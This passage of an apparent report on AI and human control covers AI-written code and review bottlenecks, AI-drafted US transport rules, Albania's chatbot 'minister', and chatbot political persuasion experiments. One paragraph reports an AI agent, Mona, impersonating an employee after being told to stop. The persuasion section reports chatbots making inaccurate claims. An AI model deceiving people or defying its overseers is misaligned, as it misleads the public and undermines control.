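The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that revert counts miss many defects and are a poor measure of how hard the code will be to maintain.

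A low revert rate doesn't necessarily mean that people made the choices in the software. The theatre's email might work perfectly with either time, so nobody would revert the change, even though no person had chosen the time that customers read.

### Why much more code led to only a little more software

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and collaborating on code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI at the time of adoption were probably using it privately. With all the tools combined, including agents that work alone, developers saved 180 per cent more sets of edits. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases. App stores had more new apps, but total use of new apps did not rise.

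The economists' explanation is that every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and that neither can easily replace the other. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much while human effort stays the same, their formula for the next stage's output is

gain = [*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*)

where *θ* measures how strongly this stage depends on the earlier one, and *ρ* depends on how easily one input replaces the other. Their estimate of that ease of replacement, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, gives *ρ* = −3. Suppose *θ* is one half. Doubling the amount of code then raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would add no more than 26 per cent.

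In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar bottleneck at 718 firms. Coding agents raised the firms' output of code by 20 to 30 per cent but had no statistically significant effect on the number of tasks or projects they finished. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

If no code can reach customers until a reviewer has read it, reviewers have leverage over the company. But this bottleneck also gives the company a reason to bypass them. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises managers to look for places where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help. The company that ordered the doubling eventually did this with its reviewers' work, by letting some changes through with AI review and automatic approval.

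### How much code AI writes at the AI laboratories

AI companies have gone furthest in handing over the writing, though their figures count different things:

- *Anthropic.* In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more if one includes scripts and experiments.
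- *Google.* AI generated 75 per cent of new code in April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, as EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports.
- *OpenAI.* The available figures concern people rather than code. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, gives the share of staff who use the company's coding agent. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports on leading engineers at both companies who had stopped writing code themselves by January.

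Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on what is counted. Anthropic's chief executive said that AI wrote 90 per cent of the code on many of the company's teams, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI's average share of merged code across the company was closer to 50 per cent.

A high share of AI-written code does not prove that people write less code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If AI wrote four-fifths of that code, the remaining fifth would still be 1.6 times the 2024 amount, although some of it came from other automatic tools. Authorship is also a poor guide to influence. An executive who dictates letters decides what they say without typing them. People who no longer write code may therefore still control it, unless they approve it without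 scrutiny, they lose the skill to do the work themselves, or their company can no longer afford to stop using AI.

### Approval without scrutiny

A reviewer with twice as many changes to read can work longer, read each one less carefully or let some through unread. At the company in the doubling study, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with reviewers having a fixed amount of attention.

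However, reviewers silently approved about half of all pull requests even before the order, and a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. Reviewers also did not trust AI more than they trusted their colleagues. He et al. compared AI-written changes with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that the AI-written ones drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to merging. Scrutiny seems to have declined because reviewers had too much code of every kind to check. If so, limiting how many changes each reviewer has to approve would help more than warning reviewers not to trust AI.

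AI systems have gained some power to block code changes. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer reads every proposed change before it can merge. At OpenAI, an AI security scan checks every pull request and automatically blocks any it flags, according to a Chinese account of a podcast with Tibo Sottiaux, who heads the company's Codex product (龙, in *Codex主管Tibo*). Whoever sets the scan's rules can therefore stop changes that both the author and a human reviewer want.

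### Loss of the skills needed to take the work back

Developers learn how a program works partly by writing it, debugging it and reviewing one another's changes. If agents do all of this, a team may no longer know how to take the work back, even if it still has the right to.

The survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) asked developers about programming with and without AI. With AI, they reported less control over the design of their code and more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. They also spent less time stepping through code to see how it behaves, reading documentation and talking problems over with colleagues. But finding and fixing bugs was practically unchanged, and solving hard problems independently was too, though only by a narrow margin.

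Some remarks by Anthropic's staff are similar to the worrying half of these answers. One employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

This is evidence that developers lose familiarity with particular programs, which is different from losing the ability to program. A developer who has forgotten how the booking website works may relearn it in a week, perhaps with an AI system's help, while someone who never learned to program would need years. The claim about skills most needs a measurement of how well people can work without AI, and neither the survey nor the remarks provide one.

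Code review also spreads knowledge across the team. Sottiaux called it a ritual in which colleagues exchange information and agree on their goals. He expects AI to take over the checks for correctness and security, but thinks people must still discuss whether a change is worth making, though not necessarily during review. That could work if companies set aside time for the discussion, but a target for merged pull requests gives them no reason to do so.

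### Dependence that makes withdrawal costly

A team may have the skill to take its work back from AI agents but not enough people to do it. At the company in the doubling study, spending on one AI tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The company's code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. Without AI, its developers would have to maintain the larger codebase at their old speed. At the April 2026 volume of changes, reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many to cover the same share as before.

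In a more extreme example, Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody would do such work by hand, so a company that builds on it comes to rely on agents.

A company can rely on AI without relying on one supplier. The company in the study dropped Cursor, one of its two main AI coding tools, in February 2026, and its output kept rising. Individual changes are also easy to undo until later ones build on them, but the whole way of working is probably hard to reverse. Any loss from withdrawing AI altogether can only be estimated, because the company was still increasing its use of AI when the study ended.

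### The people who configure the agents

When developers wrote the code, a chief engineer who wanted every team to handle time zones the same way had to persuade them, and some would have ignored the instruction or talked the engineer out of it. With agents, the chief engineer can add a line to the standing instructions that every agent reads. The rule then applies to thousands of changes, and a developer who would disagree with it may not know it exists.

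Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents do not end power struggles in an organisation but shift the main source of leverage to whoever controls the agents' goals and permissions. Shariff draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished the right to give an order from the probability that people will obey it. An agent that usually follows its instructions makes obedience more likely, so the right to instruct it is worth more. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a related, older point about technology in general in *People, IT, and Structuration (PIS)*, which is that designers build their own assumptions about work into the tools others have to use.

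Both papers are theoretical, and Shariff has not yet tested the proposed ways of measuring who actually holds authority. The doubling study gives the claim some support. After June 2025, 82 per cent of the company's pull requests went through automated review, whether or not the author was using AI that month, so a decision about how to set up the review system affected nearly everyone at once. By contrast, output changed only slightly immediately after the chief technology officer's order. Configuring a system may change an organisation more reliably than giving its staff a target.

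An agent may not follow its configuration, though. Mona, the AI agent in charge of the Stockholm café, impersonated a second employee after Andon Labs had told it to stop. Instructions also leave most questions open. If nobody has written a rule about time zones, the agent falls back on habits from its training, which the model's developer may never have thought about either. The reviewer then loses influence over the email without anyone else clearly gaining it.

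### How delegation can give people more influence

A theatre manager who wanted clearer emails used to need a developer with time to spare. With an agent, the manager can describe the change and have a working version the same day. By the counterfactual test, the manager has gained influence, because the emails now change when the manager wants them to.

In the doubling study, starting to use AI raised managers' output of pull requests by about 86 per cent, compared with 27 to 42 per cent for engineers at different levels. Managers had shipped little code before, so a modest number of extra changes is a large percentage increase, but they were getting things built that they used to have to ask for. Anthropic similarly says that each of its engineers and researchers is directing far more work than before.

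Supervising agents may also give ordinary developers more say. New employees at Anthropic usually carry out tasks that somebody else has specified. With experience, they choose their own methods and eventually which problems to work on. If agents carry out the specified tasks, junior staff might make these choices much earlier. Employers also do not seem to be replacing developers on a large scale yet. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of coding agents on employment, and their estimate rules out a fall of more than 2.9 per cent in the firms' total staff. Their estimate for engineers alone is less precise and does not rule out a larger fall.

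In the survey, by contrast, developers reported less control over design with AI. Both findings could be true at the same company. The manager who gets the email changed without asking a developer takes influence from the developer, who might have refused or suggested something better. Whether workers gain from supervising agents probably depends on how many agents each worker supervises and whether they can refuse a change without missing a target.

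### Evidence that would separate the two readings

More output, a high share of AI-written code and a low revert rate can all occur whether or not reviewers still have effective control. A company could learn more by slipping harmless changes into the review queue that work correctly but go against the team's stated wishes, such as one that sends an email at a time the team didn't want. Reviewers' approval is still a meaningful check if they catch most of these changes even in busy weeks, but they have lost effective control if they catch few, and fewer as the queue grows.

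A second experiment would test whose preferences shape the software that customers receive. The company could give similar tasks to several developers, ask each to aim for a different design, and see whether the released versions differ accordingly. It could then keep the requests the same and change the agents' standing instructions. The software should reflect the developers' preferences if delegation strengthens them, but it should depend more on the standing instructions than on the developers' requests if control has passed to the people who configure the agents.

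To test developers' skills and their dependence on agents, randomly chosen teams could work without agents for a few weeks. Being unable to explain their own program, or to repair it in an emergency, would be stronger evidence of dependence than working more slowly. Slower work alone would prove little, because anyone is slower without a good tool. Repeating the trial each year would show whether it was becoming harder for developers to take the work back.

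## AI in government rule-writing and procurement

A government may need years to undo a bad safety rule or public contract, whereas software developers can often undo a bad change the same day. The people affected by the government's mistake also can't switch to another provider. Officials in two countries have announced that AI will take part in such decisions. The US Department of Transportation plans to have a language model write most of the text of its regulations. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot the title of minister and promised that public purchasing would become free of corruption.

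### Drafting US transport rules with Gemini

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica described the department's plan, using internal records and interviews with six employees. Complex federal regulations can take months or years to write, but at a demonstration in December 2025 a presenter told more than 100 staff that a version of Google's Gemini model could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, later said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that a rule should go from idea to White House review in 30 days. He also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone", according to notes of the meeting.

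The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a *notice of proposed rulemaking*, the public filing in which an agency proposes a rule and explains why. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The presenter was not much concerned about errors, since staff would correct them. Another employee concluded that their job would be to "proofread this machine product".

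By then the department had used AI to draft one rule, for the Federal Aviation Administration, but had not published it. In April the law journal article *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) still described the department's project as a reported plan. US law does not generally require agencies to disclose that a model wrote a draft, so the published rules are a poor guide to how much the department has used AI to write them. Two technology officials in the administration doubted Zerzan's suggestion that the department was leading the way, and one attributed the claim to marketing.

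The idea extends beyond one department. According to a leaked presentation, the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, proposed in 2025 to abolish half of all federal regulations, partly by having AI draft the documents for lawyers to edit.

### From a draft to a binding rule

Before a proposed rule can bind anyone, the agency normally has to publish it, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones and issue a final rule that explains its reasons. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a White House office, reviews important rules before they are proposed and again before they are made final.

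| Stage | AI's part | How people can still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | none in the reported plan | leaders decide what to regulate, within the laws Congress has passed |
| First draft | most of the writing | staff can rewrite the draft or throw it away |
| White House review | none in the reported plan | reviewers can send the draft back |
| Public comment | some agencies use AI to sort comments | anyone can object or supply evidence |
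| Final rule | not specified | the department can change or drop the proposal |
| After publication | none in the reported plan | a court can strike the rule down, and Congress can repeal it |

Officials who sign a rule would still have formal control over it, but drafting with AI would probably shift effective control over its content from specialist staff to political leaders. A general counsel who wants a weaker rule on pipeline inspections currently has to get it from specialists, who may argue, delay or point out that the evidence is against it. With Gemini, the general counsel could have a draft the same afternoon. But political leaders rarely have a view on every definition and threshold in a long regulation. If staff don't have time to form one either, those details will come from the model's output without anyone in the department choosing them.

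### How a first draft sets the agenda

Suppose an official asks an AI model to draft a rule to make trains carrying toxic chemicals safer, and the model proposes inspecting the brakes once a year. Railway companies say every 18 months would be enough, safety groups ask for every six months, and the department settles on nine. Everyone has had a say, but only about the brake inspections the model proposed. Someone working without that draft might have asked whether the trains should slow down near towns.

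An official who gives a model only a few keywords, instead of asking for a specific rule such as one on brakes, lets the model set the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz described this kind of agenda control, but here it can happen without anyone intending it. Proofreading the draft is a poor way to notice options the model left out, even though it can catch errors such as a wrong citation.

US law makes it harder for a department to depart from its first published draft. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that people have had a fair chance to comment on it. If the comments convinced the department that a speed limit would work better than brake inspections, it would probably have to publish a new proposal and start the consultation again.

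A draft rule that AI produces in 20 minutes is easy to abandon before publication. Staff could ask for five proposals that take different approaches and compare them, which nobody would do if each took six months. Used this way, AI could reduce the influence of the first draft. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it makes sense to try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism. A 30-day deadline gives staff little time to scrutinise what the tools produce.

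### More proposals than people can answer

A road safety charity might have two engineers, each of whom needs three weeks to study a proposal and write a useful comment. In a year of 45 working weeks, they can answer 30 proposals. If a government department publishes 20, the charity can comment on all of them. If it publishes 100, the charity has no influence on at least 70. A large carmaker can hire more lawyers and answer all 100. Both have the same right to comment, but the extra volume shifts influence towards organisations that can afford to hire more staff.

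The department's own staff, like reviewers on software teams, may start approving work without scrutiny if they have too much to read. By the time of ProPublica's report, the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, net of new hires, since President Trump's return to office. More than 100 of those who left were lawyers.

The charity could also use AI, perhaps to produce 100 competent comments. Because the agency must answer significant objections, this would slow it down, and it might then use AI to summarise the comments and draft replies. Justin Ubert, a cybersecurity official at the department, predicted something similar at a conference in January. He said many people see humans as a "choke point" for AI, and he expected humans eventually to oversee "AI-to-AI interactions". Comments would still give people influence if good objections changed the final rules. If final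 rules increasingly matched the proposals, however strong the objections, that would suggest the consultation had become a formality.

### The legal status of Albania's AI minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the website through which Albanians apply for public services. In September 2025 Rama presented it as a member of the new cabinet and said that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". (A *tender* is a competition in which companies bid for a public contract.)

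DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree approving the 16-member cabinet did not include Diella. The decree instead made Rama responsible for Diella's "creation and functioning", in the translation quoted by Manila Bulletin (2025). Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. The Albanian Government's website still calls Diella Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but the title carries no vote in cabinet and no power to sign anything.

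On 18 September Rama had a video of Diella shown in parliament, in which the avatar declared itself "constitutional". Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. According to Fortune (2025), the government's programme passed with 82 of 140 votes. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the avatar had been a distraction, because the opposition debated it instead of the programme. The governing party had enough seats to pass the programme anyway, so the episode probably changed no votes, but the public missed a debate in which ministers would have had to defend their plans.

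### What Diella does and who runs it

The government says that Diella had handled 972,000 interactions by September 2025, and that 36,000 documents issued through the website carried its digital seal. All of this is help with paperwork and doesn't involve choosing who wins public contracts. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj called Diella "just a chatbot", and in February 2026 he still saw no public evidence that it was anything more (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

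Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, came to a similar view in May. She understood from her enquiries that the government would buy a different AI system for procurement, and she judged Rama's announcement to be close to public relations. Rama has since described a larger future role for Diella. On 17 November 2026 he said that the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system and that Diella was being prepared for it, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government release. The release also says that humans will still make the decisions. Kokonozi (2026), in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, reported the same day that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement in autumn next year, probably 2027 (Media and Information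 Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*).

More than a year after Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that the AI system Diella would make public tenders incorruptible, there was no public record of it judging one. No official has lost influence over a contract to Diella, and there is no evidence yet that it has prevented corruption.

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built and runs Diella. In December 2025 a court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. Courts have ordered more than €40 million in property and money seized. The agency's director and deputy director faced charges, but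 as of August prosecutors had indicted nobody. A businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure was arrested on 26 August, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026).

### Who would control an AI-assisted tender

Before an Albanian ministry buys something, it writes a technical specification and sets a maximum price. Companies then bid, officials evaluate the bids and award the contract, and losing companies can complain. Rama says Diella will supervise the specifications, the price limits and the evaluation. It will also pull information on each bidder from more than 40 public registers, so companies no longer have to collect certificates.

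A purchase specification can determine who wins a contract before anyone bids. If a hospital needs a scanner and the specification gives the exact dimensions of one manufacturer's model, even a fair evaluation will pick that manufacturer. An AI system that wrote neutral specifications could prevent this, unless an official could tell it which dimensions to require.

If the planned system goes ahead, officials will keep formal control because they will make the award, but their effective control will depend on whether they can reject the system's ranking without risking their careers. In a country where rejecting it might look like taking a bribe, many would probably accept it. Whoever set the scoring rules would then decide most tenders. Under the decree, Rama is ultimately responsible for Diella, so an AI system that he presents as a way to take politics out of purchasing could give the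 prime minister's office more say over purchasing decisions.

Albanian law does little to settle this. Amendments from 2024 allow AI to help draft tender documents, support auctions, monitor contracts, and freeze or unfreeze a tender after a complaint. Brojka objects that they don't specify how anyone will check the system or who is liable when it goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act, which Albania has promised to adopt as a candidate for membership, may not fill the gap. DW describes systems like Diella as high-risk under the Act, but Brojka notes that a procurement system might escape the strictest rules if it only prepares work that a person later reviews. That exemption makes sense for sorting files, but it could also cover writing a tender's specifications, since that is preparatory work too.

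### What is lost with officials' discretion

An official who can choose between bidders can take a bribe for the choice, which is the best argument for automating it. But the same discretion lets an official refuse to sign a rigged award, or notice that a rule makes no sense in a particular case. Officials can also tell outsiders what is happening. The public knows about the Department of Transportation's plan in such detail because the department's employees talked to reporters. A government that needs fewer officials has fewer people who can obstruct it, much as a state that relies on oil revenue instead of taxes has less reason to listen to taxpayers.

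Australia's experience shows what can happen without such people. Between 2015 and 2019, its welfare agency used an automated calculation, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid. The system involved no modern AI. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on the person's earnings in each fortnight.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a student might have earned $1,200 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the yearly total of $15,600 gives $600 a fortnight, so the student would appear to have hidden $600 in every fortnight on benefits. They would get a demand for repayment unless they could prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years ago. Staff had compared the same records before Robodebt, but they usually contacted the employer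 or investigated the case before claiming a debt. The agency dropped most of that work under the scheme and wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 430,000 people.

### Taking decisions back

It took years to stop Robodebt, even though the law was on the claimants' side. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The agency accepted these rulings for the people concerned, did not appeal, and kept using averages for everyone else. In November 2019 the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court and stopped raising debts from averages alone. It later refunded the money, and a royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". Individual appeals can thus correct many errors without changing the rule that causes them. If an agency can settle with the few who complain, changing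 the rule requires someone to get a ruling that covers everyone.

American courts have more direct power over a rule, and they have used it against the Department of Transportation before. In the early 1980s the department dropped a requirement for cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the department had not given adequate reasons, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. An agency needs good reasons to repeal a rule as well as to make one, so a plan to abolish half of all regulations by machine would face the same test. Judges look for those reasons in the explanatory text that the presenter in December reportedly called "word salad". A court can also reject a rule because the agency overlooked an alternative, so commenters can challenge an AI's first draft by pointing out options it left out.

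A fluent model might make it easier for an agency's decisions to survive review in court. Judges mostly examine the reasons an agency gives, and a model like Gemini can supply plausible reasons for a decision that an official made on other grounds, or that nobody thought about at all. Opponents with good evidence could still expose a weak argument, but they would need the time and money to sue.

Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities in both houses. The president can veto this, so it works mainly against rules left by a previous administration. Agencies can also skip public consultation in some cases. In April 2025 Trump told them to do so when repealing rules they considered unlawful, using an exception for "good cause".

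Companies in Albania use the procurement appeals system heavily. The state commission that handles complaints received 1,151 in 2024, and 42 of the 1,050 decisions it issued that year went on to court, according to Euronews Albania's *EU Report*. But the system only works if losing bidders are not afraid to appeal. Prosecutors say that suspects in the AKSHI case used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals (Tirana Times). They also suspect that an entrepreneur was kidnapped for the same purpose. If software automatically restarted a tender once a complaint was withdrawn, such threats would work faster, whereas an experienced official might wonder why a company with a strong case had suddenly given up.

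Prosecutors can act without a complaint from a losing bidder. In October 2025 they indicted Albania's deputy prime minister for allegedly manipulating tenders for a €190 million tunnel (International IDEA's *Albania* (2025)). Auditors can also act on their own initiative, and AI can strengthen human control by helping them do so. Brojka describes a Brazilian system that flags possible fraud in tenders as they happen, and Portugal's Court of Auditors uses AI to make up for a shortage of staff and money. These tools let people investigate contracts they would not have had time to read, and still decide for themselves what to do about them.

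None of these institutions can do the original work. A court that strikes down a rule on trains carrying chemicals sends it back to the department, which then needs engineers and lawyers who can write a better one.

### Less corruption, faster service and equal treatment

Rama has figures that appear to support his reforms. In 2012, the year before his party came to power, 31 per cent of procurement procedures were negotiated directly with a company, without competition. Last year the share was 2.4 per cent. In 2025 only 23 per cent of contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. If these figures are right, they are impressive, but Albania achieved them before AI had any part in awarding contracts, so they are better evidence for legal reform and electronic tendering than for Diella.

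A tender can be rigged even when several companies bid. In the AKSHI case, prosecutors allege that some companies took part in tenders only for show. A tender with two sham bidders and a chosen winner would still be recorded as having three bidders. An AI system trained on past awards could learn from such cases to treat the favoured companies as the best. Brojka recommends that officials filter suspect tenders out of the training data, which is sensible, but they can only remove the ones they know about.

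The promise of speed is more believable. If Diella can fetch 40 registers' worth of certificates, companies save time and people give up no important decisions. Drafting safety rules faster could also save lives, since people may die while a good rule is delayed. The gain would be smaller than the 20-minute figure suggests, because the other stages remain. If a rule takes 12 months to draft and another 18 for review and consultation, cutting the drafting to one month shortens the whole process from 30 months to 19. A lawsuit over a careless draft could easily add those 11 months back.

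Robodebt treated everyone equally by applying the same formula, but that formula hurt people whose earnings went up and down. A faulty formula harms everyone it doesn't fit at once, so it can harm more people than a corrupt or prejudiced official, who harms only the people they deal with. But a uniform fault is also easier to prove and correct than corruption, because investigators have to catch corrupt officials one by one. One test case was enough to end Robodebt's income averaging across Australia.

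That advantage depends on whether outsiders can find out what the formula is. The Albanian government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable. When DW looked into it in October 2025, the government had released no details of Diella's training data, its code or the people who supervise it. In August 2026, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee a tender.

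## Experiments on political persuasion by AI

Citizens can vote out a government that makes poor regulatory or purchasing decisions, but their votes depend partly on what they read and hear. If AI systems can change many people's political opinions, whoever directs those systems gains discursive power. Since late 2024, researchers have tested whether AI can change opinions by having tens of thousands of people discuss politics with chatbots. A single conversation often changes opinions more than a campaign advertisement, at least among people paid to take part. Effects in daily life appear to be much smaller.

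### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "Britain should build more nuclear power stations" from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with a chatbot that argues for the statement. The other half, the control group, talk with a chatbot about gardening. Then everyone rates the statement again. If the first group's average rises from 50 to 61 and the control group's rises from 50 to 51, the persuasive effect is 10 points, because ratings rose by one point even without any persuasion.

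Random assignment is necessary because people who choose to discuss nuclear power with a chatbot may already be changing their minds. If researchers randomly assign people to have the conversation or not, the two groups are alike on average, and the conversation is the only likely explanation for a large difference in their views afterwards.

A 10-point effect on this scale is an average, so everyone might have moved a little, or a few people a long way. It doesn't measure the percentage of people who switched sides. Some researchers therefore measure the change in the percentage of people who support a policy, which is easier to compare with votes.

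In many of these experiments, the computer also assigns which side the chatbot takes. This nearly applies the counterfactual test directly, but the experiments measure influence on a survey answer given a few minutes later, not on an election.

### Training, instructions and the size of the model

The largest of these studies appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still get their fee. The study compared several ways of making a chatbot more persuasive:

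| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, both by GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open Llama models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
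| Tailoring the arguments to the person | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference in persuasiveness most likely came from *post-training*, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. A company could therefore make its model more persuasive without building a bigger one, perhaps without intending to.

The second model in the table was trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies tended to change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. So a group without much money could also build a persuasive chatbot, and the open model's developer could do little to stop it.

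Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, made little difference. The chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to rely on facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, and that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

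The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot that has to produce dozens of supporting facts may run out of true ones. A campaign could therefore insist on accuracy without necessarily becoming much less persuasive, but it would have to check the claims itself, because its audience is unlikely to.

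### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

On the same day, *Nature* published *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, in which Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations took roughly six minutes, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025).

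Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. This was about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the two previous elections. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, said that about one in 25 participants in the US and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing how they intended to vote (News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*).

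The largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. This may be because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump long before the experiment, while few had thought much about psychedelics.

Facts were again important, as chatbots that could not use them were much less persuasive. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims. They had been told to stick to facts, so a campaign could spread falsehoods through a chatbot without telling it to. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. This may have made some of them wary, but it also meant they were paying attention.

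### Newer models against advertisements and debating champions

Older chatbots were about as persuasive as ordinary campaign material. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared two Claude models with videos by human advocates and found that the chatbots were not consistently more persuasive.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models from four companies. One question was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Four of the models raised support for this by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. The chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, far more than anyone can say in a minute of video, so the study compared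 two ways of campaigning without equalizing the amount of argument. Instructing the models to use facts did not make all of them more persuasive, and it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from about 17 points to 13.

AI models have also been more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. After coaching, the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

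The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver, and it may be smaller in speech, because listening takes longer than reading. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong.

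### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion has little political effect unless people act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot made people more likely to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

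The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change people's minds but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with a petition, while the signatures they won came mainly from people who already supported it. Researchers who measure only opinions would therefore miss the effect of a campaign that used AI to mobilise its own supporters. Signing a petition takes only a minute, so the effect on voting or joining a protest could be much smaller.

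### How quickly the effects fade

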